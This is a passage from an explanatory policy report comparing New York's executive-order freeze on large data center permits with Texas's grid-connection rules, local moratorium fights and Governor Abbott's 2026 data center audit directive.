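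New York's last well-known freeze of this kind lasted seven years, far longer than planned. In 2008, Governor David Paterson ordered a similar study of high-volume hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, a method of extracting natural gas. DEC issued no fracking permits during the study, which it finished in 2015, and the state then banned the method. Environmental groups see this as a good precedent, though a developer would not. At a rally in October, these groups asked Hochul to slow the data center review and give the public as large a part as it had in the fracking study, according to readMedia's *STOP THE RUSH TO BUILD AI DATA CENTERS!* (2026).

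The Order also does not require new rules to be in force before DEC resumes issuing permits. A GEIS can recommend limits on noise or water use, but other agencies or the legislature might have to adopt them. DEC could attach conditions to individual permits in the meantime.

### The governor's authority

A New York governor can direct how state agencies use the discretion the legislature has given them, but she cannot make new law by executive order. In *Rapp v. Carey* (1978), the state's highest court struck down an order by Governor Hugh Carey that required many state employees to disclose their finances and limited their outside activities. The court held that Carey had gone beyond any policy the legislature had enacted.

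Hochul's order is more cautious. It gives instructions only to state agencies, covers only permits that DEC has some freedom to refuse, and leaves local governments alone. On matters that belong to the Public Service Commission, such as who pays for grid upgrades, it mostly tells DPS to "consider" a policy rather than adopt one. Even so, Davis Wright Tremaine lists four unsettled questions: whether the governor can suspend permit processing, whether the order amounts to a regulation issued without formal rulemaking, whether some developers have vested rights, and whether the state can treat similar projects differently based on the status of their paperwork.

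The suspension of processing looks the most open to challenge. The Uniform Procedures Act generally gives DEC 15 days to tell an applicant whether an application is complete, and longer for some permits under federal programs. If DEC misses the deadline, the law treats the application as complete. A developer could argue that an executive order cannot suspend a deadline set by the legislature. The state might answer that an application is not complete until the required environmental review reaches a certain stage, and that the review of a large data center must wait for the GEIS. A court would have to decide whether that is the real reason for the delay or a pretext for the freeze.

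The vested rights argument would help fewer developers. In New York, a developer usually acquires a vested right by doing substantial work and spending substantial money under a valid permit. Buying land and filing an application do not meet that test.

No developer appears to have sued over the Order by early December. Challenges to state administrative actions usually have to begin within four months, which for the Order itself ended in mid-November. A developer could still challenge a later DEC decision on its own application. The lawsuits over the fracking freeze offer little guidance, because in 2014 a judge dismissed them for lack of standing without deciding whether the state could wait so long. The trustee of a bankrupt gas company and a landowners' group had brought those cases.

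The industry also has a practical reason not to sue. If a court struck down the Order, Hochul would have a stronger reason to sign the Act, which has a lower threshold and, as a statute, would be harder to challenge on these grounds. Julie Samuels, who heads the trade group Tech:NYC, called the Order "a pretty moderate position" and told Campbell that her group, whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers it to the Act.

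### What the agencies had to deliver

The Order assigns work during the freeze to DEC, DPS and Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency. The technical conference and white paper in the table come from an earlier schedule the Public Service Commission set in February.

| Task | Agency | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Investment Framework | Empire State Development | September 12, 2026 | Published September 15 |
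| Working group on data center connections | DPS | September 12, 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Report on how utilities study large loads | DPS | October 12, 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Technical conference | DPS | December 31, 2026 | Took place October 28 |
| White paper on connecting large loads | DPS | February 12, 2027 | Pending |
| Report on water withdrawals | DEC | July 14, 2027 | Pending |
| Grid Acceleration Fund | DPS | No deadline | Under consideration |
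| Final GEIS and findings | DPS | No deadline; target of July 2027 | Comments on draft scope closed November 4 |

Empire State Development published an outline of its community investment framework for data centers in July and took comments until August 13, according to Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026). The final version came out three days after the 60-day deadline, which had fallen on a Saturday. It recommends that local governments seek at least $1 million in community investment for each megawatt a data center demands, as Ward (2026) reported in *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers*. The smallest data center under the Order would therefore have a target of $50 million, about a tenth of what such a building typically costs, not counting the servers.

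The figure is a starting point for negotiations, not a tax or a fee. The money could go to roads, water systems, housing, schools, child care or job training, according to *New York urges $1 million community investment per data center megawatt* (2026). The framework also advises local officials to resist broad non-disclosure agreements, ask for annual public reports on jobs, energy and water, and weigh the payments against any tax breaks. Weighing them is sensible because a town could win $50 million in investment and give up more than that in property taxes. A town willing to refuse a project has the best chance of getting the full amount, while one that badly needs the tax revenue may settle for less.

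The Public Service Commission opened Case 26-E-0045, its proceeding on connecting large loads, on February 12, five months before the Order. The proceeding aims to make connections more predictable for large customers and to protect other ratepayers from the cost (New York Public Service Commission, 2026). The commission already applied a "beneficiary pays" principle, under which a new customer is responsible for the upgrades it makes necessary. Mondaq's *New York State Public Service Commission Initiates New Proceeding* (2026) lists the original timetable as written comments in the spring, a technical conference by the end of the year and the white paper in February.

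The Order directs the working group to resolve problems with connecting data centers and to apply the beneficiary-pays principle to them. DPS must also review, with the utilities that own the state's high-voltage lines, whether those utilities' studies can estimate the costs that a data center imposes on others. Phillips Lytle notes that in June federal regulators had asked the grid operator and the same utilities to justify their methods, so the two reviews may overlap.

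The third piece, the Grid Acceleration Fund, is meant to keep ratepayers from paying for lines to data centers that never open. Data centers might have to pay for grid improvements in advance, contribute to an insurance pool, support new clean energy, and join demand response programs, which reduce customers' power use when supplies are short. But DPS only has to consider the fund. Until the commission adopts something like it, the Order's only new protection for ratepayers is the delay of some projects.

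DEC must assess whether its rules on water withdrawals account for the water data centers use. If a data center buys water from a city system instead of pumping its own, its use may appear in the state's records only as part of the city's total. The report is due on July 14, 2027, which is also the one-year target date for the GEIS, but the Order does not make the end of the freeze depend on the report.

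**The scope of the GEIS.** The GEIS is DPS's most important product and its most disputed. The Order directs DPS to assess the effects of building and operating data centers, including energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the burden on disadvantaged communities. The Public Service Commission issued the draft scope on September 17. According to *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026), the study will examine effects on electric customers and on host communities, including their water supplies, air quality, noise and public health.

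A letter from 24 environmental groups, however, called the same document too narrow because it concentrates on how data centers connect to the grid, according to readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026). The groups wanted the study to cover all the effects of data centers, not only those of changing the connection rules, and wanted defined roles for DEC and the state health department. The Natural Resources Defense Council's campaign page, *Protect New York from Data Center Threats*, also objected that the draft left out the effects of construction and operation. *Who pays for AI?* (2026) reported that the coalition also wanted clearer answers on utility costs and protections for communities.

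Both descriptions can be accurate. A study of new connection rules can have chapters on water and noise but examine only how the rules would change water use and noise, not how data centers themselves affect a town. The problem arises partly because the commission designed Case 26-E-0045 to reform grid connections, and Hochul then attached a general environmental study to it. But if the final scope keeps the narrow approach, DPS will have trouble showing that it followed the Order.

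The scope of the state's study will also matter after the freeze. Under New York's review rules, a project that fits within the conditions of a completed generic environmental impact statement (GEIS) may not need its own full impact statement. A thorough study could therefore speed up later projects without hiding their effects. If the study is thin, developers could argue that the state had already examined effects it had barely looked at, or individual towns could again have to settle those arguments themselves.

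The public had 30 days to comment on the draft scope, followed by a two-week extension to the day after the election. Krueger, Kelles and 54 other legislators had asked for a longer extension and for hearings around the state, according to the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026). New York City filed comments with similar concerns about the study. Earthjustice, an environmental law organization, criticized the October 28 technical conference, saying presenters had assumed that fossil fuels would power data centers until 2035–2040. On November 16 it formally asked the commission for a second conference on renewable energy, according to readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026). The review was still under way on December 1.

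### The Order beside the Act

The Act is broader in most respects, but the Order is stricter in one that matters a great deal.

| | The Order | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| Position in early December | In force since July 14 | Passed June 4, not signed |
| Smallest data center frozen | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| Approvals frozen | DEC's discretionary permits | All new DEC approvals |
| Projects spared | Those with complete applications before July 14 | Those under construction when the Act takes effect |
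| End of the freeze | When DPS submits the final GEIS and findings | One year after signing |
| Grid costs | DPS considers a fund | Utilities must charge large data centers separately |
| Host communities | Voluntary guidance | Owners must pay for local programs |
| Renewable energy and labor | No binding standards | Binding standards from 5 MW |

If Hochul signed the Act while the Order was in force, a project of 50 MW or more would have to qualify for an exemption under both to proceed. A developer with a complete application who had not started building would be exempt from the Order but not from the Act. A developer who had started building but still needed a discretionary permit would be exempt from the Act but not from the Order.

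In *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, Kelles called the Order a step in the right direction but wrote that data centers below 50 MW can still have significant effects and that the Act's study would be broader. Her strongest point is that DPS is only asked to consider ways to protect ratepayers under the Order, while the Act would make a separate rate class mandatory.

She also welcomed that the freeze will last until the state finishes its review. The Act's fixed one-year freeze could end before the review does. In this respect, Hochul's version is closer than the Act to the three-year bill that Kelles and Krueger first proposed. The Order's weakness is that Hochul can withdraw it alone, while repealing the Act would require both the legislature and the governor.

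Hochul has not answered these criticisms one by one, beyond her office's explanation in July that the bill needed more work. During the campaign she promised that, whatever she decided about the bill, data centers would have to "bring their own power" or pay a premium for electricity. She also said she wanted a policy guaranteeing host communities millions of dollars in benefits. Hochul and the sponsors both want data centers to cover their costs, but the sponsors want a statute to require this, and she has so far relied on regulators and voluntary guidance.

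The governor announced in a July press release that she would seek to repeal the sales tax exemptions for very large data centers. Davis Wright Tremaine expects her to pursue a bill on infrastructure costs in 2027 as well.

### What the election changed

Hochul made the Order a main theme of her reelection campaign and featured it in advertisements. Blakeman accused her of "saying no to the fastest-growing industry in the world" and asked what she had been doing for the previous four years. A Siena University poll in August found that voters supported the moratorium by two to one. In September, 63% said they would not want a data center near their part of the state after the moratorium ended.

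Hochul's win on November 3 is weak evidence of support for the moratorium, although Liz Moran of Earthjustice said the result had "confirmed" that the moratorium was right. In a Quinnipiac University poll in October, only 2% of likely voters named data centers as the most important issue in their choice for governor, compared with 22% for the economy and 19% for the cost of living. The Siena polls are better evidence that the Order was popular.

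The result removed the most obvious threat to the freeze. Blakeman opposed it, and as governor he could have revoked the Order as soon as he took office on January 1, 2027. Hochul's new term runs to the end of 2030, long enough to see the study through even if DPS is very late. The Order and its one-year target for the study are unchanged. The legislative session normally ends in June, a month before that target, so legislators who want to act on data centers in 2027 will probably have DPS's white paper but not its final study.

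## How Texas came to act: grid rules, local fights and the June orders

More than a year before the Directive, Texas had begun to change how data centers connect to the grid, with new rules on power lines and who pays for them. Residents also complained to counties and cities about noise, water use and the loss of farmland, but those governments could do little about most projects. Governor Abbott was still promoting the industry in November 2025 and took up the issue in June 2026.

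### Senate Bill 6 and the queue

Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), the state's law on large electricity customers, took effect on June 20, 2025. According to the City of Fort Worth's *Data Centers*, the law was meant to manage these customers' rapid growth and protect households during grid emergencies. It applies mainly to customers of 75 MW or more. A developer must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that it controls the site, and disclose any similar request it is making elsewhere in Texas. Developers often request power at several sites and build at only one, so a queue of requests can include the same data center more than once.

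SB 6 also requires data centers that connect after 2025 to have equipment that lets the utility cut their power in an emergency. A data center needs approval from the PUCT, the state's utility regulator, to take power directly from an existing power plant. The legislature left many of the details to the PUCT, which was still writing its connection standards in the spring of 2026.

Until then, the local transmission utility studied each project separately and sent the study to ERCOT, the grid operator, for approval. When several projects wanted to use the same lines, a study became unreliable once a neighboring data center it had left out signed up, and the utility might have to redo it. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reported that the system was built for 40 to 50 projects and that 225 new requests had overwhelmed it.

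ERCOT's preliminary April forecast put peak demand in 2032 at about 368 GW, more than four times the record of 85.5 GW from August 2023. Large projects accounted for over 250 GW of the forecast. Texas could not plausibly build enough power plants for all of them in six years, so ERCOT needed a way to tell which developers were serious.

### How Batch Zero works

In response, ERCOT decided to study the projects together. Its board approved the first joint study, called Batch Zero, on June 2, and the PUCT approved it on June 18. The rules, set out in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), apply to new customers of 75 MW or more and to existing ones that add at least that much. Developers had to meet most of the conditions by July 10, and their utilities had until July 24 to send ERCOT the evidence. ERCOT would then put each project in one of three classes by August 7.

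| Class | What a project not yet drawing power generally needed | What ERCOT does |
|---|---|---|
| Already studied ("base load") | Complete and valid studies, a site, money for grid work, and proof of commitment to build | Counts it as demand the grid must serve, with no further study |
| To be studied | At least one approved technical study, a site or an option on one, and security of $50,000 per MW | Studies it and allocates power for each year from 2028 to 2032 |
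| Left for a later study | None; this class takes every other project | Allows no connection until a future study |

Most developers seeking base-load status could prove their commitment in one of two ways. One was to show that they had ordered all equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive, had told contractors to start on the grid connection, and had a customer under contract for at least five years. Companies building for their own use did not need a customer. The other was to show that they had every discretionary local approval, such as zoning, and binding contracts to build the data center and its substation. Projects that helped justify new lines in the Permian Basin, the oil region of West Texas, qualified under an earlier state plan. Data centers that were already running also qualified.

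ERCOT also had to decide whether a project's old studies were still valid. It listed projects by the date they finished their studies and agreements, then checked whether each study included the projects with an earlier claim in the same area. A project with an outdated study could still enter Batch Zero in the second class.

The $50,000 per MW comes to $3.75 million for the smallest eligible project and $50 million for a 1 GW campus. That would deter someone from filing speculative requests at ten sites, but it is only about half a percent of the typical cost of building a data center. The sworn statements may screen out speculative projects better. A company officer had to attest before a notary that the developer held the land and, for base-load status, that the equipment orders or building contracts existed. ERCOT could demand documents or inspect sites until April 9, 2027, and had to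 remove a project if a statement was false in any material respect.

April 9 was also the deadline for ERCOT to tell each developer how much power the study found the grid could reliably supply in each year. Suppose a developer asks for 500 MW and the study finds room for 80 MW in 2028, 200 MW in 2029, 350 MW in 2030, 300 MW in 2031 and the full 500 MW in 2032. The rules do not let an allocation fall from one year to the next, so ERCOT would lower the 2030 figure to 300 MW. An allocation below 100 MW generally counts as zero for a project of this size, so the developer would get nothing in 2028.

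A developer that wanted more power sooner could also let ERCOT cut its consumption when local lines were full, or build its own power plant and accept a limit on what it drew from the grid. The American Public Power Association notes that a data center with no grid connection would generally fall outside the process.

After receiving the results, developers would have 30 days to sign a connection agreement or lose their place. ERCOT would then refine its list of new lines and publish a final plan in the fall of 2027. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that ERCOT expected to open applications for the next study, Batch 1, in the summer of 2027, so a project that missed Batch Zero would wait about a year to apply again.

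ERCOT had planned to classify the projects first and check the sworn statements afterward, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). The Directive required the checks first, so ERCOT missed the August 7 date. It issued conditional classifications on September 3, according to a client note from the law firm Baker Botts (2026), and has since said that it will miss the April date too.

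### Counties without zoning power

Batch Zero could determine only whether the grid had room for a data center. Outside the cities, the question of whether neighbors wanted one fell to counties, which have no general zoning power. Robert Paterson, a land-use specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the state has always treated counties as "rural toddlers".

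Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, had at least eight large projects pending when its commissioners considered a moratorium in February. On the day of the vote, State Senator Paul Bettencourt, a Houston Republican who chairs the Senate's local government committee, wrote to the attorney general that counties had no authority to impose one and asked for an investigation of any county that did. The commissioners voted the moratorium down.

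On May 12, commissioners in Hill County, about 55 miles south of Fort Worth, voted 3–2 for a one-year data center moratorium in unincorporated areas, apparently the first by a Texas county. Insurance Journal reported that several developers had approached the county in the preceding weeks and that Commissioner Jim Holcomb called the pause a matter of public health and safety. The county's attorney questioned at the meeting whether the moratorium was legal, according to FOX 4's *Texas county lifts data center moratorium amid pressure from developer lawsuit*.

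The developer RCM Hill sued in federal court on May 27, asking for $100 million in damages. It had spent more than 16 months and nearly $1 million planning Project Aquila, a 1,235 MW data center, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026). It had also contracted to buy more than 800 acres for over $80 million. RCM Hill argued that the county had exceeded its powers and that the moratorium would keep the project out of Batch Zero. The July 10 deadline was six weeks away, so even a short pause could have made the company lose its place.

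The claim came to nearly $2,900 for each of Hill County's roughly 35,000 residents. On June 4, the commissioners voted unanimously to rescind the moratorium and adopt a checklist of requirements for developers. Goldenstein (2026) reported that County Judge Shane Brassell, the head of the county government, still considered the moratorium a success because some of the less desirable projects had left the county. RCM Hill later withdrew the suit, and the county agreed to pay $100,000 toward RCM Hill's legal fees, according to KXXV, a local television station.

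The settlement left open whether a county could legally impose a moratorium, because no court had ruled on the question. Paterson had thought that a county moratorium was legally defensible if it had an end date and the county needed time to study risks to health and safety. But few counties can afford to test that in court. Tom Green County in West Texas dropped its own plans because of the lawsuit, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation. Austin County, west of Houston, adopted a moratorium in July despite the risk of being sued.

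### What San Marcos and Fort Worth could do

Cities have more power. San Marcos, between Austin and San Antonio, became the first in Texas to ban data centers when its council voted 4–3 on June 16 to make them ineligible in every zoning district. The ban has no end date, though some reports called it a moratorium. The council had rejected the same proposal in the spring. Lorenzo Gonzalez, one of the members who changed sides, said that the promised benefits "remained speculative" while residents' concerns were unresolved, according to Ma (2026), in *San Marcos becomes the first Texas city to ban data centers*.

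The city had no data center proposals within its limits when it passed the ban, though developers had proposed at least two nearby in unincorporated Hays County. In February, the council had refused to annex a 200-acre site for another data center. Outside the city, Hays County's commissioners could only pass a non-binding resolution asking for a pause.

Bettencourt said he would challenge the ban under two state laws. House Bill 2559, from 2025, limits how long a city can halt development, and he considers the ban effectively a moratorium. Land-use experts told Ma that the law did not apply, because San Marcos had changed its zoning instead of suspending approvals. The second law, which opponents call the "Death Star" law, is a bigger threat to the ban. Since 2023 it has barred cities from passing rules that conflict with state law in several broad fields, though its exact reach is unclear.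 No court appears to have ruled on the San Marcos ban by early December.

Other cities looked for ways to keep data centers out without a ban. Lockhart allows them only in heavy industrial zones, which exist in two parts of the city, and Kerrville added water-capacity approvals to its zoning code. A Lockhart council member said small cities feared lawsuits they could not afford to fight.

Fort Worth chose a moratorium, and its experience shows that a Texas city can gain little from one. In June, city staff proposed permanent rules for data centers, but the zoning commission voted 7–4 against them in July. A majority of the council then called for a moratorium to allow more time for research, according to KERA News' *Majority of Fort Worth council members call for data center moratorium* (2026). On August 11, eight days after the Directive, the full council voted unanimously to start the moratorium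 process.

State law requires two public hearings, two readings of the ordinance and written findings that justify the moratorium. Fort Worth held its first hearing on November 10 and has tentatively scheduled the final vote, which requires a supermajority, for February 23, 2027. By then, the city will have spent more than six months preparing the moratorium. San Antonio, which discussed a moratorium in August, estimated that the process would take about three months. Fort Worth's moratorium would last 90 days and could be extended once for another 90. Projects with a zoning application already on file are exempt, so developers who knew of the plan in August will have had half a year to apply. Once a moratorium ends, the city cannot impose another on data centers for two years.

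The council took two other steps on August 11. One was to create a commission of outside experts and residents, which delivered 19 recommendations in November. They include keeping data centers at least 350 feet from places such as homes and using cooling systems that reuse their water. Eight continue what the city already does, and none takes effect unless the council adopts it.

The council's other step, which may have mattered more, was a 10–1 vote to require every new data center application to include evidence that the PUCT and ERCOT had approved the project's grid connection. Texas Policy Research's *Fort Worth Moves Toward Data Center Moratorium*, which opposes the moratorium, points out that the Directive had just interrupted those approvals. A large project therefore could not meet the city's requirement until the state resumed them. This gave Fort Worth some of the effect of a moratorium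 immediately, but only for as long as the state's pause lasts.

### Abbott's June 10 letter

When Google announced a $40 billion investment in Texas in November 2025, Abbott called the state "the epicenter of AI development". He had received over $2 million from people and companies linked to the technology and AI industries since the start of 2025, according to E&E News, cited in *Gov. Greg Abbott calls for ban on data center development* (Goldenstein and Guo, 2026). His office declined to comment when Hill County passed its moratorium in May.

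By then he had political reasons to reconsider. He was running for a fourth term, and his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, would call for a full moratorium until the legislature could act. In a University of Texas poll, nearly two-thirds of rural Texans opposed data centers in their communities. The Texas Tribune found that almost 60% of the data centers planned or under construction were in state House districts that had voted for Donald Trump, so the complaints were coming largely from Republican areas.

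Six days after Hill County backed down, Abbott (2026) wrote to the heads of the PUCT and ERCOT. He ordered the PUCT to make data centers pay for all of their electric infrastructure and to ensure that connecting them would lower residential bills. A data center that pays only for its own lines leaves other customers' bills about where they were, so to lower those bills it must also take over part of the cost of the existing grid. The PUCT had until July 31 to start reducing what households pay for transmission. Both bodies also had to review their powers and report by July 17 on what they had done and what new laws they needed.

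The letter did not pause anything. Its other half listed measures that Abbott promised to pursue in the 2027 legislative session. The regulators' reply, which he released on July 24, covered some of the same subjects. The right-hand column below follows the Office of the Texas Governor's summary, *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (2026).

| Subject | Abbott's proposals for 2027 | The regulators' reply |
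|---|---|---|
| Grid costs | Write into law that data centers pay their own | Changes to payment rules begun |
| Power supply | Data centers must add generating capacity | Rules to stop them diverting existing power from the grid |
| Water | Efficient technology, such as closed-loop cooling, in all new data centers | No cooling standard |
| Reporting | Large data centers report electricity and water use every year | A law requiring data centers to register and give this information |
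| Taxes | Repeal the sales tax exemptions | No proposal |
| Neighbors | Setbacks, noise reduction and similar measures | No proposal |
| Reliability | No specific proposal | A law clarifying the regulators' power to set further requirements |
| Foreign control | No proposal | Extend an existing infrastructure security law to large data centers |

Closed-loop cooling recirculates the same water instead of letting it evaporate. Fort Worth estimates that a data center on 100 acres uses 300,000 to 1 million gallons a month with closed-loop cooling and 4 to 6 million with evaporative cooling. Houses on the same land would use about 2 million. The requirement would therefore address much of the complaint about water, at least for water used on site.

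The tax proposal involves the most public money. The Texas Tribune had reported that the sales tax exemption would cost the state $3.2 billion over two years. In his letter, Abbott called for repealing the exemption, but in a press release the same day, his office described a plan to "phase out outdated tax incentives", which could let companies keep existing exemptions for some time.

Abbott presented the July reply as proof that regulators were carrying out his orders, but much of the work had started before his letter, which mainly added pressure and a deadline. Companies were already filing comments on Batch Zero in early March. The rules on diverting power and on cutting consumption in an emergency correspond to duties in SB 6. The reply also lists finished work alongside work that regulators had only begun, such as the changes to how data centers pay for the grid.

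The Data Center Coalition welcomed the June proposals and said its members already followed many of the recommended practices. Abbott's letter did not propose giving counties any power to refuse a project. At a campaign stop in Bullard, East Texas, on June 30, Abbott went further than the letter and said the state "must prohibit" AI data centers in rural neighborhoods. His campaign said this was consistent with the letter, but the letter proposed setbacks and noise controls, which regulate how a developer builds, and contained no prohibition.

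### A moratorium without a legislature

Another statewide Republican official, Agriculture Commissioner Sid Miller, had already called on May 18 for a temporary moratorium on new hyperscale data centers until Texas had assessed their long-term effects on its infrastructure, farms and communities. In *For the Future of Texas, Pause Data Centers*, Miller (2026) asked for independent studies of water use and grid reliability and for protection of productive farmland. He argued that a pause would give lawmakers and regulators time to write rules before the industry outgrew them.

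Miller did not say how long the moratorium should last or how large a data center had to be to count as hyperscale. He also had no power to impose a moratorium, since his department does not approve land use or grid connections. He was due to leave office, which made it easier for him to criticize a governor of his own party. On July 24, the day Abbott released the regulators' reply, Miller renewed his call for a special session of the legislature. Abbott had cited the withdrawal of a proposed East Texas data center as a success for his policies, and Miller accused him of wanting "a victory lap because one project walked away", according to San Saba News' *Call renews for special session to protect Texas agriculture* (2026).

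Miller had to ask Abbott because the Texas legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, and only the governor can call a special session. The next regular session begins on January 12, 2027. A special session lasts up to 30 days, and legislators can pass laws only on subjects the governor chooses. Abbott had not called a special session on data centers by August 4, when Miller asked again and said the Directive was no substitute for legislation.

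Without a special session, a statewide measure in 2026 had to come from the executive branch. Freezing environmental permits, as New York had done in July, would have stopped fewer projects in Texas. The state generally allows emergency generators and cooling towers under a "permit by rule", which covers any operator that meets standard conditions, so the environmental agency often has no individual approval to withhold. Large data centers that wanted grid power, however, needed ERCOT's approval. The governor appoints the members of the PUCT, which oversees ERCOT, and on August 3 he turned to both.

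## Texas's August directive: the audit and what it holds up

Abbott (2026) wrote to Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the PUCT, and Pablo Vegas, ERCOT's chief executive, telling them to audit "all data centers advancing through ERCOT's interconnection process" before approving any more. He also told them to deny a connection to any project that failed to comply with state law, PUCT or ERCOT requirements, or the audit. The letter came four days before ERCOT was due to tell developers how it had classified their projects for Batch Zero, its first joint study of large loads.

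Abbott's letter said that no "additional" data centers could be approved, which did not affect those that already had approval. The accompanying press release, the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), described a wider pause, saying regulators had to finish the audit before "any data center project moves forward". ERCOT worked from the letter's narrower wording and tried to keep projects on schedule if they were close to connecting.

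### What developers must disclose

Besides checking compliance, the PUCT and ERCOT had to collect five kinds of information from each project:

- **Public money:** every state or local tax break, grant or other subsidy that the project has received or expects.
- **Power:** expected annual and peak consumption, and any progress toward building or buying on-site generation.
- **Water:** expected annual and peak consumption, where the water will come from, and the type of cooling.
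- **Neighbors:** plans for noise, lighting, setbacks, traffic and emergencies.
- **Ownership:** who owns and controls the project.

Abbott wanted most of these answers for the legislation he had promised in June. He did not say why he asked about ownership. In July, however, the regulators had suggested extending a state law on foreign control of infrastructure to large data centers, and applying such a law would require knowing who owns them.

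The Directive sets no limits on water use, subsidies or noise. A developer who plans to cool a data center with millions of gallons from a town's aquifer can pass the audit by answering truthfully, provided the project meets existing rules. Ignoring the questions means failing, even if the project is much better designed. The audit can therefore remove speculative or dishonest projects from the queue, but it does little for a resident who objects to a well-financed project next door.

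Abbott set no deadline for the audit and, as Gibson Dunn pointed out, did not specify how much detail developers had to give about their corporate structure, so he left regulators to work out both. The level of detail matters because a typical data center belongs to a company set up for that one project, and that company may belong to an investment fund with hundreds of investors.

### The reasons and the 474 gigawatts

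Abbott's main reason was grid reliability. He wrote that ERCOT was considering about 474 GW of connection requests and that about 90% of the new requests were from data centers. That comes to roughly 427 GW, or five times ERCOT's record peak demand of 85.5 GW. The total had risen from 439 GW in May, an increase of 35 GW in under three months, which is more than New York's record peak demand.

Developers will not build all of this, but even a small part of it would strain the grid. If they completed a fifth of the data center capacity, the new demand would match the grid's record peak and continue day and night.

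Abbott's other reason was that some data centers had failed to answer a PUCT survey about their water and power use, which the legislature had ordered in the state budget. He wrote that this made the audit "necessary" because regulators could not make informed decisions without the figures. But a survey of current usage presumably goes to data centers that are already running, while the audit applies to those seeking a connection. An operator that ignored the survey and has no plans to expand would lose nothing under the Directive. The Directive puts more pressure on companies that already run data centers in Texas and want to build more, as many of the largest do.

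He also cited questions raised at recent legislative hearings and public meetings about the effects on the grid and local communities.

### ERCOT's timetable

On August 10, ERCOT asked the PUCT for exceptions to several Batch Zero deadlines, including the August 7 deadline for classifying projects, which it had missed because the Directive required it to check developers' sworn statements first. It also paused the Batch Zero studies while it carried out the audit.

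The other exceptions were meant to limit the disruption. Four times a year, ERCOT tests whether the grid would remain stable with the next group of large customers connected. Normally, a project can enter this test only if it is classified as base load, which means it has already been studied. ERCOT asked to include unclassified projects that looked eligible, six in the August round and up to 17 in November. It said that passing the test would not allow them to draw power.

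ERCOT had also fallen behind on reviewing the computer models that developers submit to show how their equipment behaves during a grid disturbance. Under the original schedule, ERCOT would have reported any faults in the models by August 7, and developers would have had until August 31 to fix them. ERCOT proposed instead to give each developer the same 24 days, counted from the date of its notice.

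At a PUCT hearing on August 14, ERCOT estimated that it would audit 250 to 300 Batch Zero projects with a total demand of about 200 GW. It had already planned to audit several of them (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). The 200 GW is about 42% of the 474 GW in Abbott's letter. Most of the remaining requests probably came from developers who had not met the conditions for Batch Zero and could not have won approval before a later study anyway.

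ERCOT told the hearing that the checks would take several months but fewer than nine. Nine months would have lasted into May 2027, past the April 9 deadline for the Batch Zero results.

On August 20, ERCOT gave the PUCT a firmer target of finishing the audit by December. It could question more than 400 large and medium-sized power users, according to *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (Weber, 2026). This higher number includes projects between 25 and 75 MW, which are too small for Batch Zero. ERCOT had estimated that these projects totaled 8,766 MW, equal to about 4% of the Batch Zero total.

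On September 3, ERCOT sent developers conditional classifications so they could plan around a likely result. On September 18, it released its questions on community impact (Weber, 2026, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*). These were separate from its checks on whether large projects were ready to build, and the two carry different risks for developers. ERCOT had announced in August that it would remove a project from Batch Zero if the developer made a materially false sworn statement or failed to answer the readiness questions. A project removed this way could presumably apply to the next study, though Abbott's letter calls for denial and doesn't mention a second chance.

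On November 5, ERCOT reported that 93% of 465 projects had answered the community impact questions, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). ERCOT considered this enough for "a statistically meaningful analysis". That standard would be reasonable for a survey, but it is odd for this audit because Abbott had asked for information from each project and ordered regulators to deny those that did not comply. About 33 projects had not answered. Some of their developers may have given up on building, in which case the questions helped identify projects that were unlikely to go ahead.

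ERCOT plans to report its full findings to the PUCT on December 10, and the commission is due to discuss them on December 17. As of early December, then, the audit is nearly complete. ERCOT does not appear to have published how many projects have failed or withdrawn, and there is no sign that approvals for grid connections have resumed.

### What the delay costs

The audit delayed ERCOT's long-term load forecast as well as Batch Zero. ERCOT uses the forecast to decide where the grid needs new lines, and had expected to finish it by mid-August. It wanted to replace some of the developers' projections with the demand of projects that had qualified as base load, but it had to classify the projects first. Officials said on August 20 that the pause could also affect ERCOT's reliability assessment (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

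The order was meant to protect the grid, but it delayed two documents that planners use for that purpose. ERCOT argued that waiting would make the forecast more accurate. It is probably right, since its preliminary version had demand more than quadrupling by 2032. A forecast that counts projects nobody will build could lead utilities to build lines that other customers must pay for, which would cost far more than a delay of a few months.

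The delay to Batch Zero is more serious for developers. ERCOT now expects to miss the April 9 date for results. Lenders and customers are reluctant to commit until developers know how much power they will get.

Three days after the Directive, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reported an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that the audit could cost projects up to $15 billion. Spread over 49.8 GW, this is at most about $300,000 per megawatt, which is 3% of what a data center typically costs to build without its servers and six times the security developers had to post to enter Batch Zero. BloombergNEF made the estimate before ERCOT had announced a timetable.

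### The pause on environmental permits

On September 21, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. He told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which handles air pollution and construction stormwater permits, to issue none to data center projects until ERCOT finished its review. This was closer to what Hochul had done in New York, and it also applied to projects that did not need the grid.

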